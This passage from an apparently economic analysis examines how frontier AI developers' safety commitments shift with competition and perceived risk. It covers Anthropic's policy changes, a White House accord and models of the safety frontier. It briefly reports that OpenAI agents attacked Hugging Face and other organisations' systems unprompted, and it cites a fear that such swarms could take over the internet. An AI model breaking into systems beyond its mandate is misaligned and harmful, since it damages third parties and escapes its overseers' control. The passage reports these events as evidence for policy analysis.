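Anthropic's commitments changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required specific safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold, and a pause if the company could not implement them. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections, posing a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The same reasoning produces tipping in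 models of shared risk, where one developer's carelessness reduces the value of another's precautions.

In February 2026, Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that Anthropic's new safety policy no longer included the promise to stop training if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

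The revised promise resembles the rule for a leader in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that a larger lead allows more safety. It also shows that a written commitment can change suddenly while conduct does not. In February, Anthropic removed a promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily delayed a training run. A researcher who measured safety by the policy text would have recorded a sharp fall that year, despite the delay.

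Amodei opposes a general pause and thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but in the same essay he makes one all-or-nothing commitment, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. On this account, Anthropic would choose partial safety while its estimate of the risk stayed within some range, and would stop completely if the estimate rose above that range. A moderately concave frontier produces the same pattern.

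### How rivals respond to a more careful company

Amodei argues that competition can also raise safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

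If he is right, safety practices can improve a developer's performance by attracting talented staff, which would make the first part of the frontier flat or even rising. The effect should be strongest for practices that outsiders can see and that don't seriously slow the developer's progress.

Mowshowitz raises two objections. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which misleads other companies about its importance. A leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, which he considers a bad trade if even the most careful company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the second problem, writing that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that leading accelerates the field.

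Embedded evaluators may be an example of a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI announced its narrower agreements about two months later. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but it had also just had a serious security incident and signed an accord that calls for outside evaluation, so the timing alone doesn't show what led to its agreements.

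Public support for pacing does not show that a rival has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all spoke in favour of pacing after the September essay. Their companies could gain from common limits even if they would not gain from slowing down alone.

Gan's model gives a benchmark for how much rivals might slow down in practice when one lab does. If one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50 to 10 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 46 percent. If it cuts its share almost to zero (0.06 percent), the others go down to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three made the same cut. The response of 4 percentage points to the first cut would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of a visible reaction would be weak evidence that rivals had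 ignored it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities does not limit speed. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman and President Trump. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Of the four layers of controls and audits outlined earlier, the accord is most specific about the first, each company's internal controls. These must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into computer systems. The other three layers check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

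The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law. The accord sets no minimum for testing time, staff or computing power. It could slow a model's development if the controls revealed a problem that took time to fix, but a company that found no problems could develop models as fast as it liked.

All six companies accepted the same four layers, so the signatures alone don't show how much safety each chose. One company could meet the commitment to outside auditing with a brief annual review and another with a permanent team of outside evaluators. Gan points out that the companies do not have to publish their audit results, which makes such differences hard to see. The meetings on standards might also raise antitrust concerns, although the standards cover safety controls rather than prices or output.

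Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page accord as deliberately light-touch. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI launched several products designed to make AI more capable and independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The accord is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to promise publicly than of what they did.

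The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. A confidential review could delay a release or require changes to a model, and outsiders might then mistake the government's influence for the company's own choice.

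### Competition, incidents and new estimates of risk

To test either prediction, we need cases in which competition changed and other influences stayed the same. The table lists the main reason that companies or people close to them gave for each of five changes above.

| Change | Date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing | By April 2025 | Pressure to release models quickly |
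| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | Rivals pressing ahead |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Results of alignment tests |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | November 2026 | Weaknesses in its misuse filters |
| Anthropic delays a training run | November 2026 | A higher standard for security and alignment |

In two of the five cases, a company reduced its precautions or commitments because of competition, and in the other three, a company became more careful because of risk. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the sample is probably biased, because companies announce new precautions themselves while news of cuts usually comes from leaks. But the cases suggest that the slowdowns of late 2026 are weak evidence of how safety responds to tighter competition.

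They are more informative about how companies respond to a higher estimate of risk. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked, unprompted, the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

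The effect of a higher risk estimate on developers' safety choices depends on the frontier. In the additive race with M = k = 1, D = 100 and a prize of 22, suppose the developers' estimate of h, the risk from one developer's careless work, rises from 10 to 12 percent. On the straight frontier, the switching point rises from 20 to 24, which is above the prize, so they go from no safety to full safety. On the concave frontier p = 1 − s², their safety level rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A six-week delay and a 14-day wait look much more like the response on the concave frontier. They could also be the first steps of a larger change, since Amodei describes the waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit.

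The causes are hard to separate even in this well-documented case. Amodei states that no safety or security incident prompted the training delay, but an incident at a rival company was one of his two reasons for the wider slowdown. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic had also become less worried about Chinese competitors, which were falling behind because US companies had made their models harder to copy. If so, part of the delay is a response to weaker competition. Another reader notes that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office, when lawmakers might be considering new rules, so part of it may be a response to expected law.

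The evidence counts against a strict version of the all-or-nothing prediction. Companies' safety grades were spread out, OpenAI cut testing time without ending it, and Anthropic slowed down without stopping. Individual decisions were often all-or-nothing, as the ladder of safeguards would predict, but no large developer in these cases dropped all of its precautions or took every precaution available. There is much less evidence that companies make small adjustments in response to their rivals' moves. That evidence is mainly statements about what they might do and one two-month gap between similar announcements.

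### Data that would separate the explanations

Partial safety could come from a concave frontier, a multiplicative payoff or both. One way to distinguish the payoffs is to increase only the prize. The table does this for the race examples from earlier sections, doubling the prize from 15 to 30.

| Frontier and payoff | Safety at a prize of 15 | Safety at a prize of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, additive | 1 | 0 |
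| Concave (p = 1 − s²), additive | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Straight, multiplicative | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A gradual fall in safety as the prize grows would point to an additive payoff on a concave frontier. No change in safety would fit a multiplicative payoff but would not reveal the frontier's shape, because the size of the prize cancels out of that payoff on any frontier. A company's market value is a poor measure of the prize, since it also rises when investors think the company is more likely to win. A large government contract open to several developers would be a better test.

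Finding the shape of the frontier requires records of individual precautions. A company could note how long each precaution delayed a release, how much computing power and staff time it used, and how much the company's experts thought it reduced the risk. If a few precautions remove most of the risk with little delay and the rest add long delays for little extra safety, the frontier is concave. The order in which the company drops precautions under pressure would help check this, because a company on a straight frontier has no reason to drop one before another.

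To measure the effect of competition, researchers would also need to know what each company believed about its rivals when it made a decision. A rival's unexpected release is useful to study if it changes the company's estimate of its lead but not its estimate of the danger. Researchers could compare planned testing time in the weeks before and after such a release, excluding cases that coincided with an incident or a new law. Weekly records would be better than quarterly ones for distinguishing a steep but continuous fall in testing time from a sudden drop.

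Embedded evaluators may be the only outsiders able to collect such data, because they can see internal schedules and talk to the staff who make the decisions. If several companies let them use a common format, they could publish the results without revealing product plans. Observing enough surprises of this kind might still take years, since there are only a handful of leading developers.
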